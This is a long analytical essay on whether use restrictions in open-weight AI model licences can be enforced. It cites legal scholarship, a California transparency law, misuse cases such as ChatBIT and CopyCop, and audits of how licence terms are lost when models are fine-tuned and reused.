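Use restrictions have the best chance of being enforced because they have less to do with copying. A ban on impersonation protects people's privacy and control over their identity, which gives a court the extra element it needs. Henderson and Lemley think policy will also favour terms against deceiving people or interfering in elections. But they warn that even these terms could face strong challenges if other judges adopt Alsup's approach. His trial-court ruling doesn't bind other judges, but because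 Meta chose California courts, a judge in a Llama case would probably at least consider it.

They expect highly specific terms to do better than vague ones, which counts against the policy's muddled ban on disinformation. The grid ban is specific and has almost nothing to do with copying, so it may be among the easiest rules to defend in court, even though it is one of the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

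### What would Meta get if it won?

Contract damages compensate for a loss, and Meta has not obviously lost anything. It gives the model away free, so it would have earned nothing from the electric company. Henderson and Lemley write that it isn't obvious what remedies developers could seek. A copyright claim would be worth far more to a developer, because a court can award statutory damages without proof of the owner's loss.

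An injunction ordering the company to stop would suit Meta better, but Meta would have to persuade the judge that the breach harms it, perhaps by damaging its reputation. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI making this argument against people who had used its model for a disinformation campaign that drew national headlines. The argument would be harder to make against a power company whose grid is working normally. Meta would also have to find out about the breach.

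The indemnity may be the most useful term in the licence. Even courts with a strict view of preemption tend to enforce promises to pay, and the amount owed is easy to establish because it is whatever the claim cost Meta. Newman and Sawicki found indemnities in virtually all the terms they studied. But Meta can use the clause only after someone brings a claim against it, and only against people who agreed to the licence. The indemnity therefore gives Meta some protection from lawsuits but doesn't stop any particular use of the model.

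Other laws offer developers little help. Llama's policy forbids removing the model's safety measures, and some scholars have suggested that doing so could count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who misuse access they lawfully have do not break that law, and someone with a model's weights already has access to the whole model. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the view that the federal ban on circumventing copy protection does not cover bypassing a model's guardrails or removing them by fine-tuning. Trade secret law doesn't protect published weights either, because they are no longer secret.

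### What developers have done so far

Companies that run their own models have enforced their terms without going to court. OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, for a political action committee that supported him. It also threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. OpenAI could do both because it controlled the users' accounts.

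Open-weight developers have done much less. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on its takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA weights as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. A takedown request asserts a copyright, and if the person who posted the material contests it, the sender normally has to sue to keep the material offline. By giving up, Meta avoided having to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights.

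Stable Diffusion seems an ideal test case because its licence forbids using the model to harass others, and people have modified it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. As far as Henderson and Lemley knew, its developers had not sued any of these people by 2025. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that made such images with modified open models. Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and neither they nor the city needed the licence to bring their cases.

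Developers may also have strategic reasons to stay out of court. Many train their models on text collected from websites, sometimes against the websites' own terms, and defend this as fair use. If a developer sued over its terms and won, it would strengthen the websites' case against it. If it lost because of preemption, companies such as Meta would find it harder to keep data collectors off their own platforms. Developers may therefore avoid a test case even if they think they could win, so the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the terms would fail. Henderson and Lemley, however, expected attempts to enforce such terms in court before long.

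### Do the terms matter if nobody sues?

Defenders of these licences reply that developers can restrict downloads to people who register. Meta's registration form provides good evidence that a particular person agreed to the licence, which solves the problem of contract formation for everyone who registers truthfully. It doesn't help against an engineer who receives a copy with the licence stripped out, and Meta still faces the same uncertainty about preemption and remedies.

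Another reply is that firms take termination seriously. A developer that terminates the licence for a downloaded model can only tell the licensee to delete its files, but many companies would probably comply. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may follow the terms to avoid long and expensive litigation, even if they would win. They say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and cite research finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Newman and Sawicki make the same point about consumer terms, which can deter people even after a court or legislature has declared them void.

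Deterrence is the strongest reply, because it doesn't depend on winning in court. But the terms also deter people whom developers have no good reason to stop. Meta's ban on removing safety measures has no general exception for good-faith research, and researchers say that terms like this discourage them from testing how safe released models are. Henderson and Lemley also worry that a long list of forbidden uses may create false security, because readers may assume that the developer can do something about a breach.

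The third reply is that use restrictions can cover harms that US law cannot. The First Amendment stops lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a company can forbid both in a contract. Henderson and Lemley accept this and would like courts to enforce some narrow use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues go further and want developers to adopt standard clauses that they can adapt with software tools. But the developer decides whether to enforce its contracts, and Henderson and Lemley expect companies to act on terms that protect them from competitors long before they act on terms that protect the public. They also worry about a few large companies deciding what people may do with a general-purpose tool. They argue that a widespread blanket ban on medical diagnosis, for example, could do harm.

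### California makes some licence terms compulsory

California's legislators relied more on licences in 2024, when they passed a law that requires some AI developers to include a particular licence term and to act when a licensee breaks it. The law's main aim is to make AI-generated images, video and audio traceable. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must embed a "latent disclosure" in such content that identifies the system that made it and the date.

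The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also required a provider that licenses its system to oblige the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add the disclosure. A provider that learned a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer do this had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

These duties were due to start on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, AB 853, which delayed the start until 2 August 2026 to match the EU's AI Act, as LexBlog reported. On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the rules came into force, he signed another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed this threshold, according to the National Law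 Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), so the law now covers small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 also rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, so the 96-hour rule may no longer apply in its original form.

Henderson and Lemley see the 2024 law as a sign of misplaced optimism. They argue that if courts won't enforce the licence term, the law amounts to a best-effort approach that gives licensees little incentive to comply. This seems slightly too pessimistic. The law required licensees to stop using a system after the provider revoked the licence, and it allowed California's attorney general and local government lawyers to seek an injunction and legal fees against those who carried on. A judge could order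 a licensee to stop without deciding who owns the weights. The provider also had a reason to act, since a breach could cost it $5,000 a day, according to the National Law Review.

The law still works poorly for open-weight models. The duty to revoke a licence began only when the provider knew about the modification, and the developer of a downloaded model usually cannot know this. An engineer who downloaded a stripped copy may not be a licensee, in which case there is no licence to revoke. The disclosure also applies only to images, video and audio, so the compulsory term has no effect on a model that produces only text.

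### Why Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. Companies write their terms alone and for their own benefit, while statutes go through a political process with public oversight. Henderson and Lemley accept that regulation can also be unreasonable, and they oppose proposals to restrict or ban open models.

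Much of what acceptable-use policies forbid, including child sexual abuse material and defamation, is already illegal in many places. For harms that the law doesn't yet cover, one proposal is for legislatures to pass new laws or for courts to let victims sue. Its main example is sexual images of people who did not consent. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images. The Act applies whether or not the person accepted the terms of the model that made them.

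## Do use restrictions bind anyone except law-abiding users?

Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama forbids fraud, terrorism and work on chemical weapons. Someone who commits fraud already risks prison, so the prospect of losing a model licence is unlikely to change their mind. Critics have turned this observation into a general argument against use restrictions:

1. People who intend serious harm already break the law, so a contract will not stop them.
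2. A licence gives the developer no new way to detect misuse of a downloaded model, and it adds little to the penalties that criminals already face.
3. The only people who change their behaviour because of a licence are those who follow rules, and they would have behaved well without it.

Use restrictions may burden harmless users and leave dangerous ones alone. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms may chill good-faith research "while not impeding bad actors". Transformer's November 2024 article *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* called the Llama policy toothless. The journalist who wrote it had asked Meta how and how often it enforced the terms, received no answer, and found no public case of enforcement.

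The argument fits criminals best. States, careless operators and companies with lawyers also run open-weight models, and the evidence about them is different.

### Criminals

Early evidence shows criminals ignoring developers' terms, even when the developer can close their accounts. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) collected 212 malicious AI services and projects between February and September 2023, most of them meant for writing malware, phishing emails or scam websites, and traced them to eight underlying models. Criminals targeted OpenAI's models most often, although OpenAI kept them behind an API. Some services seem to have used a version of Llama 2 that no longer refused requests. One service, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months.

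*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,104 open models on Hugging Face and classified 11,598 as "uncensored", meaning they lacked refusals or content filters. That total is better evidence of availability than of criminal use, since about three-quarters were compressed copies of other models, and the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was a base model from Mistral.

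Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They call both kinds malicious, but sexual role-play between adults is legal in many countries. Muah.AI, a role-play service with over 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, which its rules prohibited and which it had begun to remove. On three underground forums, only 32 of 16,106 listings concerned uncensored open models.

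Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 web applications used a model whose licence ruled out commercial use. This was a commercial term rather than a use restriction, but it is much easier to check than a ban on deception, and many operators ran public websites with paying customers. This suggests that some businesses ignore even clear terms when nobody enforces them. It also weakens the claim that developers cannot detect breaches, since a small academic team found these from the outside.

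More recent evidence suggests that open-weight models are still a second choice for many criminals. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, reports that criminals are trying self-hosted models to avoid moderation and account bans, but that these models still underperform. One seller of hacking tools called running them locally "more of a burden than something productive". Criminals therefore do care about detection and penalties, but the penalties that bother them are account bans. None of the discussions described in the digest concerned an open model's licence.

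Account bans also have limits. Lawfare describes a report on one hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. It adds that open-weight models already help expert attackers work faster, though they cannot run whole campaigns on their own.

The supply of models that do not refuse requests is large and growing. In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Researchers, hobbyists and automated systems also download these models, so the figure does not measure how many criminals use them. There is less evidence of actual crimes. Transformer cites two cases involving Llama. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that attackers had used Llama 2 against a North American financial firm, and a ransomware hacker claimed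 to have used Llama to sort through stolen data.

The first two premises hold up fairly well for criminals. The quality of the models seems to limit them more than any licence does.

### The Chinese military and Meta's defence exception

Llama's policy has banned military use since Llama 2. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported a direct breach of the ban. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

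The researchers had fine-tuned Llama on military dialogues to make a tool called ChatBIT, which gathered and processed intelligence and answered questions to support operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They claimed it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

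Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was able to do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it could do much, because the researchers had used only 100,000 dialogue records while most models are trained on trillions of tokens. Her comparison is a little misleading, because developers need trillions of tokens to pretrain a model but far fewer to fine-tune one, and the Chinese researchers got a pretrained model free from Meta.

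Pomfret and Pang found other cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States links to the PLA, wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare in the air. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. But ChatBIT became known because its makers wrote a paper about it, not because of the policy. Meta could tell the academy to delete the model, but had no practical way to make the academy comply. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly wrote that enforcement of Llama's military ban "remains a challenge".

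The case also exposes a gap in the argument against use restrictions, which wrongly assumes that everyone a developer wants to stop is already a criminal. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that the researchers broke Chinese law, and their government presumably wanted the work that the licence prohibited. The licence still failed to stop them, because a state that wants a capability has no reason to obey a foreign company's contract.

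Three days after the Reuters report, Meta relaxed the ban for the United States. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' weaknesses. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* reported that Meta was doing the same in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

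Clegg's post did not mention the acceptable-use policy. Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to it, and Meta kept the military ban in the policies for later Llama versions. A small defence start-up reading the Llama 4 policy will see the ban but no sign that Meta has waived it for large contractors, though the start-up can ask for its own exception.

Clegg called the American projects "responsible and ethical uses", but Scale AI's work sounds much like what the Chinese researchers wanted from ChatBIT, which was help with intelligence and planning. Meta was in effect deciding which armed forces could use Llama rather than which uses were too dangerous. Governments make the same distinction when they restrict arms exports, and Clegg defended the choice by saying that the United States and its allies had committed to using military AI responsibly. But a rule about who may use a model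 depends on controlling who gets it, and Meta had already published the weights.

Russia provides a second case of state-backed use. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a covert influence network that set up over 300 websites in 2025, many of them posing as local news outlets. Recorded Future concluded that the network very likely had support from Russian military intelligence. The company also identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B that the network was probably using to write articles, so that it did not have to rely on Western AI providers.

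Llama 3's policy bans disinformation, so CopyCop breached it. Whoever removed the model's refusals may not have breached any specific ban, because Meta only added its rule against removing safety measures with Llama 3.2. The distinction would matter in a lawsuit, but it probably didn't affect CopyCop's behaviour.

### Careless operators

Many of the people who create risks with open-weight models intend no harm. The cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying machines that anyone on the internet could reach and that ran such models through Ollama, a tool for running them on one's own hardware. They found thousands of these machines, many with versions of Llama or Google's Gemma, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). Outsiders could take over the machines and use them to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation at the owner's expense.

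The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. They also found hundreds of cases where somebody had explicitly removed the guardrails. An owner with a harmless prompt can still leave their machine exposed. Under the Llama policy, licensees promise not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, so a careless owner might break the terms without ever prompting the model.

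The study counted machines rather than owners, so it cannot show how many belonged to companies and how many to hobbyists. Evidence about careless firms in particular remains weak.

Licence terms could in theory do the most good with careless users, who might obey a rule if they knew about it. But as Newman and Sawicki noted, hardly anyone opens online terms, and models' responses seldom mention what the terms forbid. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when their developers' terms ruled out professional advice. Someone who builds a legal chatbot without reading the terms may therefore see no sign that it breaks them.

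A list of forbidden uses also contains no instruction to take a machine off the public internet. When Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for downstream misuse, a Meta spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's protection tools and responsible-use guide. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that AI labs are not responsible for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and provide tools and guidance. By that standard, forbidding misuse is only a small part of the developer's job.

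### Companies with lawyers

Defenders of use restrictions dispute the third premise, that people who obey a licence would have behaved well anyway. Their best evidence comes from large companies, where a licence can change what a careful company does. A power company may see nothing wrong with using Llama to help run the grid, and no law may stop it, but its lawyers could still veto the project because Meta forbids it.

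The defence exception suggests that use restrictions do affect careful companies. American contractors would have had little reason to want Meta's permission if they had thought the military ban meaningless. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced its work with Meta on 4 November, the same day as Clegg's post, and said that its engineers had already built Llama into a tool for processing large quantities of data. Meta had presumably agreed to this before the announcement. For careful companies, the ban worked more like a requirement to ask first than a prohibition, and Meta learned from their requests who wanted to use the model for military work.

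The same episode also supports the critics. From July 2023, when the ban appeared, until November 2024, American companies had a reason to seek permission, while the PLA's researchers went ahead without it. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that careful companies dropped or changed because of a model's terms.

A related reply is that some harmful uses are legal, contrary to the first premise that harm comes from people who already break the law. In many places, a political consultant could lawfully use a model to write hundreds of posts in the voices of invented voters, but the Llama policy forbids passing off output as human-written. A large consultancy that cares about its reputation might drop the idea on legal advice, though CopyCop would not. A use restriction can therefore reduce ordinary commercial misuse even if it has no effect on the worst kind.

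Companies can also switch models. If a power company's lawyers object to Llama's use restrictions, its engineers can download a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what the model is used for. The company would then be complying with Meta's terms while still using a language model on the grid. Use restrictions on one model change a careful company's behaviour much more when the alternatives are worse or carry similar terms.

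### Rules that other people can enforce

A third reply is that a licence may help with detection and penalties. Even if the developer cannot see what happens to its model, repositories and hosting companies may be able to act on a breach, and a written rule gives them a reason they can cite. Someone who finds a model that breaks its parent's licence can report it to Hugging Face without proving that it has caused harm.

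In practice, enforcement depends on the repository's willingness to act. Lin and colleagues consider uploads of uncensored models a violation of Hugging Face's content policy, but write that the company intervenes only when users report them. ThreatDown's count of more than 6,000 openly labelled models suggests that a lack of written rules is not the main obstacle to enforcement. Hosts that run models on their own machines are better placed to enforce restrictions, because they may be able to see how customers use the models.

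Developers also use the policy as evidence of responsibility when they deal with governments. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. In reply, Meta cited its responsible-use guides and its policy's ban on certain high-risk uses, Henderson and Lemley report. Transformer's journalist dismisses such statements as political cover. That may be too harsh, since a published policy commits the company to a position that critics can quote back at it, as they did over the PLA. But officials who take a ban as proof that the use won't happen will overestimate how safe the model is.

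### The cost to researchers and other lawful users

People whose work makes models safer are among the most likely to read and follow the terms. A researcher who wants to know how easily someone could remove the refusals from Llama 4 may have to do it herself, which would breach the policy. Researchers have asked for "safe harbour" provisions to protect this kind of work.

Their caution is understandable. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies disliked, accusing them of breaking the terms by training on a model's outputs. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on GPT-4's output. Both examples involve terms that protect companies from competitors rather than bans on harmful uses, but they show that people in the field take terms seriously even when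 a court might not enforce them.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. A team studying propaganda might need a model to write false news stories to test a detector. The Llama policy bans disinformation under a heading about intentional deception, but the team would not mean to deceive anyone, so it cannot easily tell whether its work is allowed. A cautious university lawyer may advise it to use another model.

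Some demand for models without refusals also comes from ordinary professional work. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models with labels related to medical advice or anatomy. A doctor may have good reasons to want frank answers about drug overdoses. Lin and colleagues also found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, and classed only 14 as designed for malicious services. They describe most of the rest as benign tools that people run on their own machines.

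Developers could reduce these burdens by narrowing the wording and explicitly exempting research. An exemption would give criminals little extra freedom, since they already ignore the ban. It would matter more to university labs, which publish under their own names and so face more legal risk from Meta than anonymous uploaders do.

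## Do the restrictions survive when a model is fine-tuned and passed on?

Use restrictions have the most effect on careful companies, but even these companies can only follow terms that reach them. Many people never visit the original developer's download page. Instead, they use a version that someone else has fine-tuned or compressed, or install an application already connected to a model. Flow-down clauses are supposed to pass the developer's terms on to these people.

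### How the terms should travel

The licence for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, forbids using the models to produce sexually explicit content, among other things. It also requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg note in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Suppose a software company fine-tunes Gemma to answer customer emails and publishes the result. A hobbyist then compresses that model to fit on a laptop and publishes the compressed version, and a third person builds an application around it.

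The company has to include the Gemma agreement with its model, and so does the hobbyist, although she has never dealt with Google. Both may choose a licence for their own changes, but they can't waive Google's conditions on the rest of the model. If both include the agreement, the application's developer receives the same list of forbidden uses as the company did. If the hobbyist leaves it out, everyone after her has to trace the model back to Gemma to find out that the list exists.

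It is less clear which restrictions apply at the two ends of the chain. The dataset the company used to fine-tune Gemma may have its own licence, perhaps one that forbids commercial use. Whether that licence limits what the company can do with the trained model depends on whether training needs the dataset owner's permission, which courts are still deciding. At the other end, the application's developer clearly distributes a copy of the model if the application includes the weights, but this is less clear if it includes only a line of code that fetches them from Hugging Face.

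Permissive licences flow down as well, but they carry only the licence text and the copyright notices.

### What a licence tag records

When the hobbyist uploads her compressed model to Hugging Face, she can give it a licence tag by editing a header in the model card, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). A tag such as "apache-2.0" names a licence without including its text or identifying the copyright owner. It doesn't show which licence the parent model had, or whether the uploader had the right to choose a new one. Hugging Face's policy calls for a separate licence file, but the site doesn't enforce this, and 93.4% of the models in the paper's sample had none.

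The uploader can also get the licence wrong. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under an MIT label although the copyright holders had not given permission, and developers trained several language models on it, including LLaMA. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

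*Don't Trust the Label* cites an earlier count in which 65.0% of Hugging Face models had no recognisable licence tag. Popular models seem to be much better labelled, since Chae and colleagues found a licence on most of those they examined. A developer with a custom licence may choose the tag "other", which an automated audit can't easily distinguish from no licence.

### Who has measured the losses

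Four audits have tried to measure what happens to licences as models are fine-tuned and passed on. Laufer and colleagues looked at models on Hugging Face and their derivatives. The other three audits, all by one group at Queen's University in Canada, followed models into software on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The first was *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). These three studies share most of their methods, so they are not independent confirmation of one another.

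The Queen's group collected licence tags from Hugging Face, along with the training data listed on each model's page. They then searched GitHub for Python files that named a model, and checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They used ScanCode to identify the licences in each application's files, then sorted licences into types. One type, "ML licences", includes the Llama and RAIL licences, so it roughly corresponds to licences with use restrictions.

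### From one model to the next

Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models, but their result on licences is based on 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative. The two had different licence tags in 14.98% of these pairs.

The licence changes ran mostly in one direction. For each pair among the 20 most common licences, the researchers checked which one more often replaced the other, then ordered the licences to fit these directions. Gemma's licence came first, followed by those for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, while Apache 2.0 and most Creative Commons licences came later. About 84% of all changes went from an earlier licence in this order to a later one. When a derivative of Gemma had a new licence tag, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, so the tag no longer pointed to Google's ban on sexually explicit content.

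Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licences that Hugging Face models report, so many of the parent models had no use restrictions to pass on. The 15% figure therefore doesn't measure how often use restrictions disappear.

A new tag does not prove misuse either. The software company might tag its email model as MIT and still include the Gemma agreement as a file, which a study of tags would miss. Leaving the agreement out would break the duty to pass on the terms, but answering customer emails would still be an acceptable use of Gemma. Laufer and colleagues write only that relaxing a licence "might constitute a violation" of the original terms.

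The wrong licence tag does more harm to later users. A publisher's lawyer who checks the company's model will see "MIT" and approve uses that Google forbids. A false label weakens the developer's contract claim, as omitting the licence does, and it also removes the warning that might have prevented the forbidden use.

### From datasets and models to applications

The Queen's group measured how often a licence was followed by one of the same type at the next link. The table gives results from two of its audits, which used different samples and slightly different counting methods. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require people to release derivative works under the same terms.

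| Link | Type of licence | Share that kept it | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | Non-commercial | 20.7% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Dataset to model | Use restrictions | 55.8% | *Don't Trust the Label* |
| Model to application | Use restrictions | 0.4% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Model to application | Use restrictions | 4.2% | *Don't Trust the Label* |
| Model to application | Non-commercial | 6.7% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
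| Model to application | Copyleft | 39.0% | *Don't Trust the Label* |
| Model to application | Permissive | 91.9% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |

The 2025 audit started from the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, but looked for applications of only 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375 GitHub repositories that used 6,999 of them. The 2026 audit included only models that declared their training data, which may be why its figure for use restrictions is higher. Either way, hardly any applications showed any sign of the restrictions on the model they used. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, 314 had a different type of licence from the model's.

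### Do dataset licences bind the model?

*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them (39%), an item with no known licence led to one with a definite licence, which the paper calls "unknown laundering". For example, the language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used by 1,656 applications, is tagged Apache 2.0. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine declare no licence and three others require derivatives to keep the same terms.

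The word "laundering" suggests wrongdoing, which tags cannot establish. The developer may have obtained permission privately, or may not have needed it. US law can treat training on copyrighted material without permission as fair use. One court accepted this defence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, while another rejected it in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where Ross had arguably trained a competing product. If training on a dataset is fair use, the developer doesn't rely on the dataset's licence and can release the model under its own terms.

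The audits partly acknowledge this. *Permissive-Washing* says it does not determine whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model. *Don't Trust the Label* says it tracks labels, not legal status, and counts vague tags such as "other" as unknown, which may inflate the total. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, so the chains also come from a small group of developers who chose to disclose it. These developers may be more or less careful about licences than the rest.

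The link from dataset to model matters least for safety, because most dataset licences in these audits concern credit, money or sharing, and a dataset with no licence has no use restrictions to lose. The same datasets also recur in many chains, and a tenth of the unlicensed ones accounted for 89.5% of the laundering cases between dataset and model. Clarifying the terms of a few popular datasets would therefore remove much of the uncertainty.

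### Does an application owe anything?

One of the four audits, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%) violated the model's licence. In 109,214 of these violations, the model had a use-restricted licence and the application had a permissive one.

That count depends on how the Queen's group read the ML licences. Its software assumes that an application must include the model's terms even when the application's own code has a different licence. Without the cases where a use-restricted model led to a permissively licensed application, the rate would be about 5%. When the group ran the same data through the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which doesn't cover use restrictions, the rate was 3.2%. The group takes the gap as evidence that older tools miss the problem, but the gap also shows how much the result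 depends on the group's reading of the licences.

That reading is doubtful for many of the applications. Code that loads a model by name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it, so the GitHub repository refers to the model but doesn't contain a copy. A developer who puts an MIT licence on that code is licensing her own work. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require notices to accompany copies of the licensed work. The Llama 4 licence extends its duty to products that "contain" the model, but a file that merely names Llama arguably doesn't contain it.

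The model's terms may still reach the user even if nothing on GitHub mentions them. If the code fetches Llama from Meta's official page, the person running it must first register and accept the licence there, so the restrictions survive. If the code instead fetches a derivative that somebody has mislabelled as MIT-licensed, the user never learns of them.

Some companies that build applications on a model must pass on its restrictions even if they don't distribute a copy of the model. For example, under BigScience's flow-down duty, a company that offers a chatbot built on BLOOM has to pass the restrictions on to its users, probably in the chatbot's terms of service. ScanCode reads only the files in a repository, so it would wrongly count a company that complied this way as having dropped the restrictions.

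The other two Queen's audits don't settle the question either. *Don't Trust the Label* suggests that developers may not realise that "integrating a model creates a derivative work", treating this as settled law. *Permissive-Washing* treats models as software dependencies, like the code libraries that programs rely on, though its authors add that they are not lawyers. Neither distinguishes applications that include the weights from those that only call the model. Laufer and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because a derivative model on Hugging Face is usually a modified copy of its parent.

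The 0.4% figure therefore shows that use restrictions almost never appear in application code. It doesn't show that 99.6% of developers broke a licence, or how many used a model for a forbidden purpose.

### Permissive licences arrive without their text

Use restrictions stay with a model only if people keep the right documents with the weights. *Permissive-Washing* tested whether people do this when the documents are short and familiar. From 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, it selected chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive licence labels (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These chains included 4,077 models. ScanCode found the full licence text with only 171 of them (4.2%), and 132 had both the text and a copyright notice.

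Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face had both documents. The applications in the chains did far better, and 91.9% of them included the full licence text.

The audit then tested 2,104 links between the few properly documented models and applications that used them, and found the model's copyright notice in 121 of the applications, or 5.75%. The search matched text, so it would have missed a reworded notice. The earlier objection also applies, since an application that only calls the model may not need to include the notice.

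Jewitt and colleagues argue that people who reuse a model without its licence text may not be covered by the licence, so ordinary copyright would apply. This seems too strong when the owner applied the licence tag, because a developer that labels its own model MIT would probably struggle to persuade a court that it hadn't given permission. The risk is greater when someone else chose the tag, as with Books3. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that anyone owns a copyright in model weights.

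The MIT licence has no safety rules, so none are lost when its text is missing. But the omission suggests that a longer document with use restrictions would have little chance of reaching the people it should bind.

### Why the terms fall away

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the threat of legal action. This fits the lack of enforcement, and some uploaders surely act deliberately, but automation may also be a cause. In their data, about 30% of derivatives' model cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and on average a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's. Fine-tuning software seems to write many of these cards, so some uploaders may accept whatever it fills in without thinking about the licence. A study of tags can't distinguish these uploaders from those who knowingly ignore it.

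The design of each site probably matters too. People on GitHub are used to putting a licence file in a project's main folder, while people on Hugging Face describe the licence in the model card. Many people use both sites, so ignorance of licensing can't fully explain why the documents are so much more common on GitHub.

Developers also have better tools for ordinary software licences. Companies routinely scan their code for copyleft terms, partly because courts enforce them. In 2024, a French appeal court ordered Orange to pay substantial damages for breaching the GPL. No comparable tool follows a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub, and no scanner can detect whether an application gives forbidden medical advice. *Don't Trust the Label* found that copyleft terms survived far more often than use restrictions when a model went into an application, though some of that is coincidence, since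 an application's developer may have chosen the GPL for unrelated reasons.

Some developers may misunderstand the terms, either treating a model like any other code library or assuming that the licence on their own application replaces the model's. Others may find that they cannot satisfy the original licence and choose a permissive label anyway.

Many of these problems would be easy to fix in principle. The software behind *From Hugging Face to GitHub* could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found between models and applications. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a project's sources next to its own and warn users when they conflict. Hugging Face could do this for derivatives whose uploaders name the parent model, but uploaders do so for only 29.6% of models. *Don't Trust the Label* also advises owners to add contracts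 or restrict downloads if they need people to comply, because a label alone won't be enough.

### Cursor and the missing credit to Kimi

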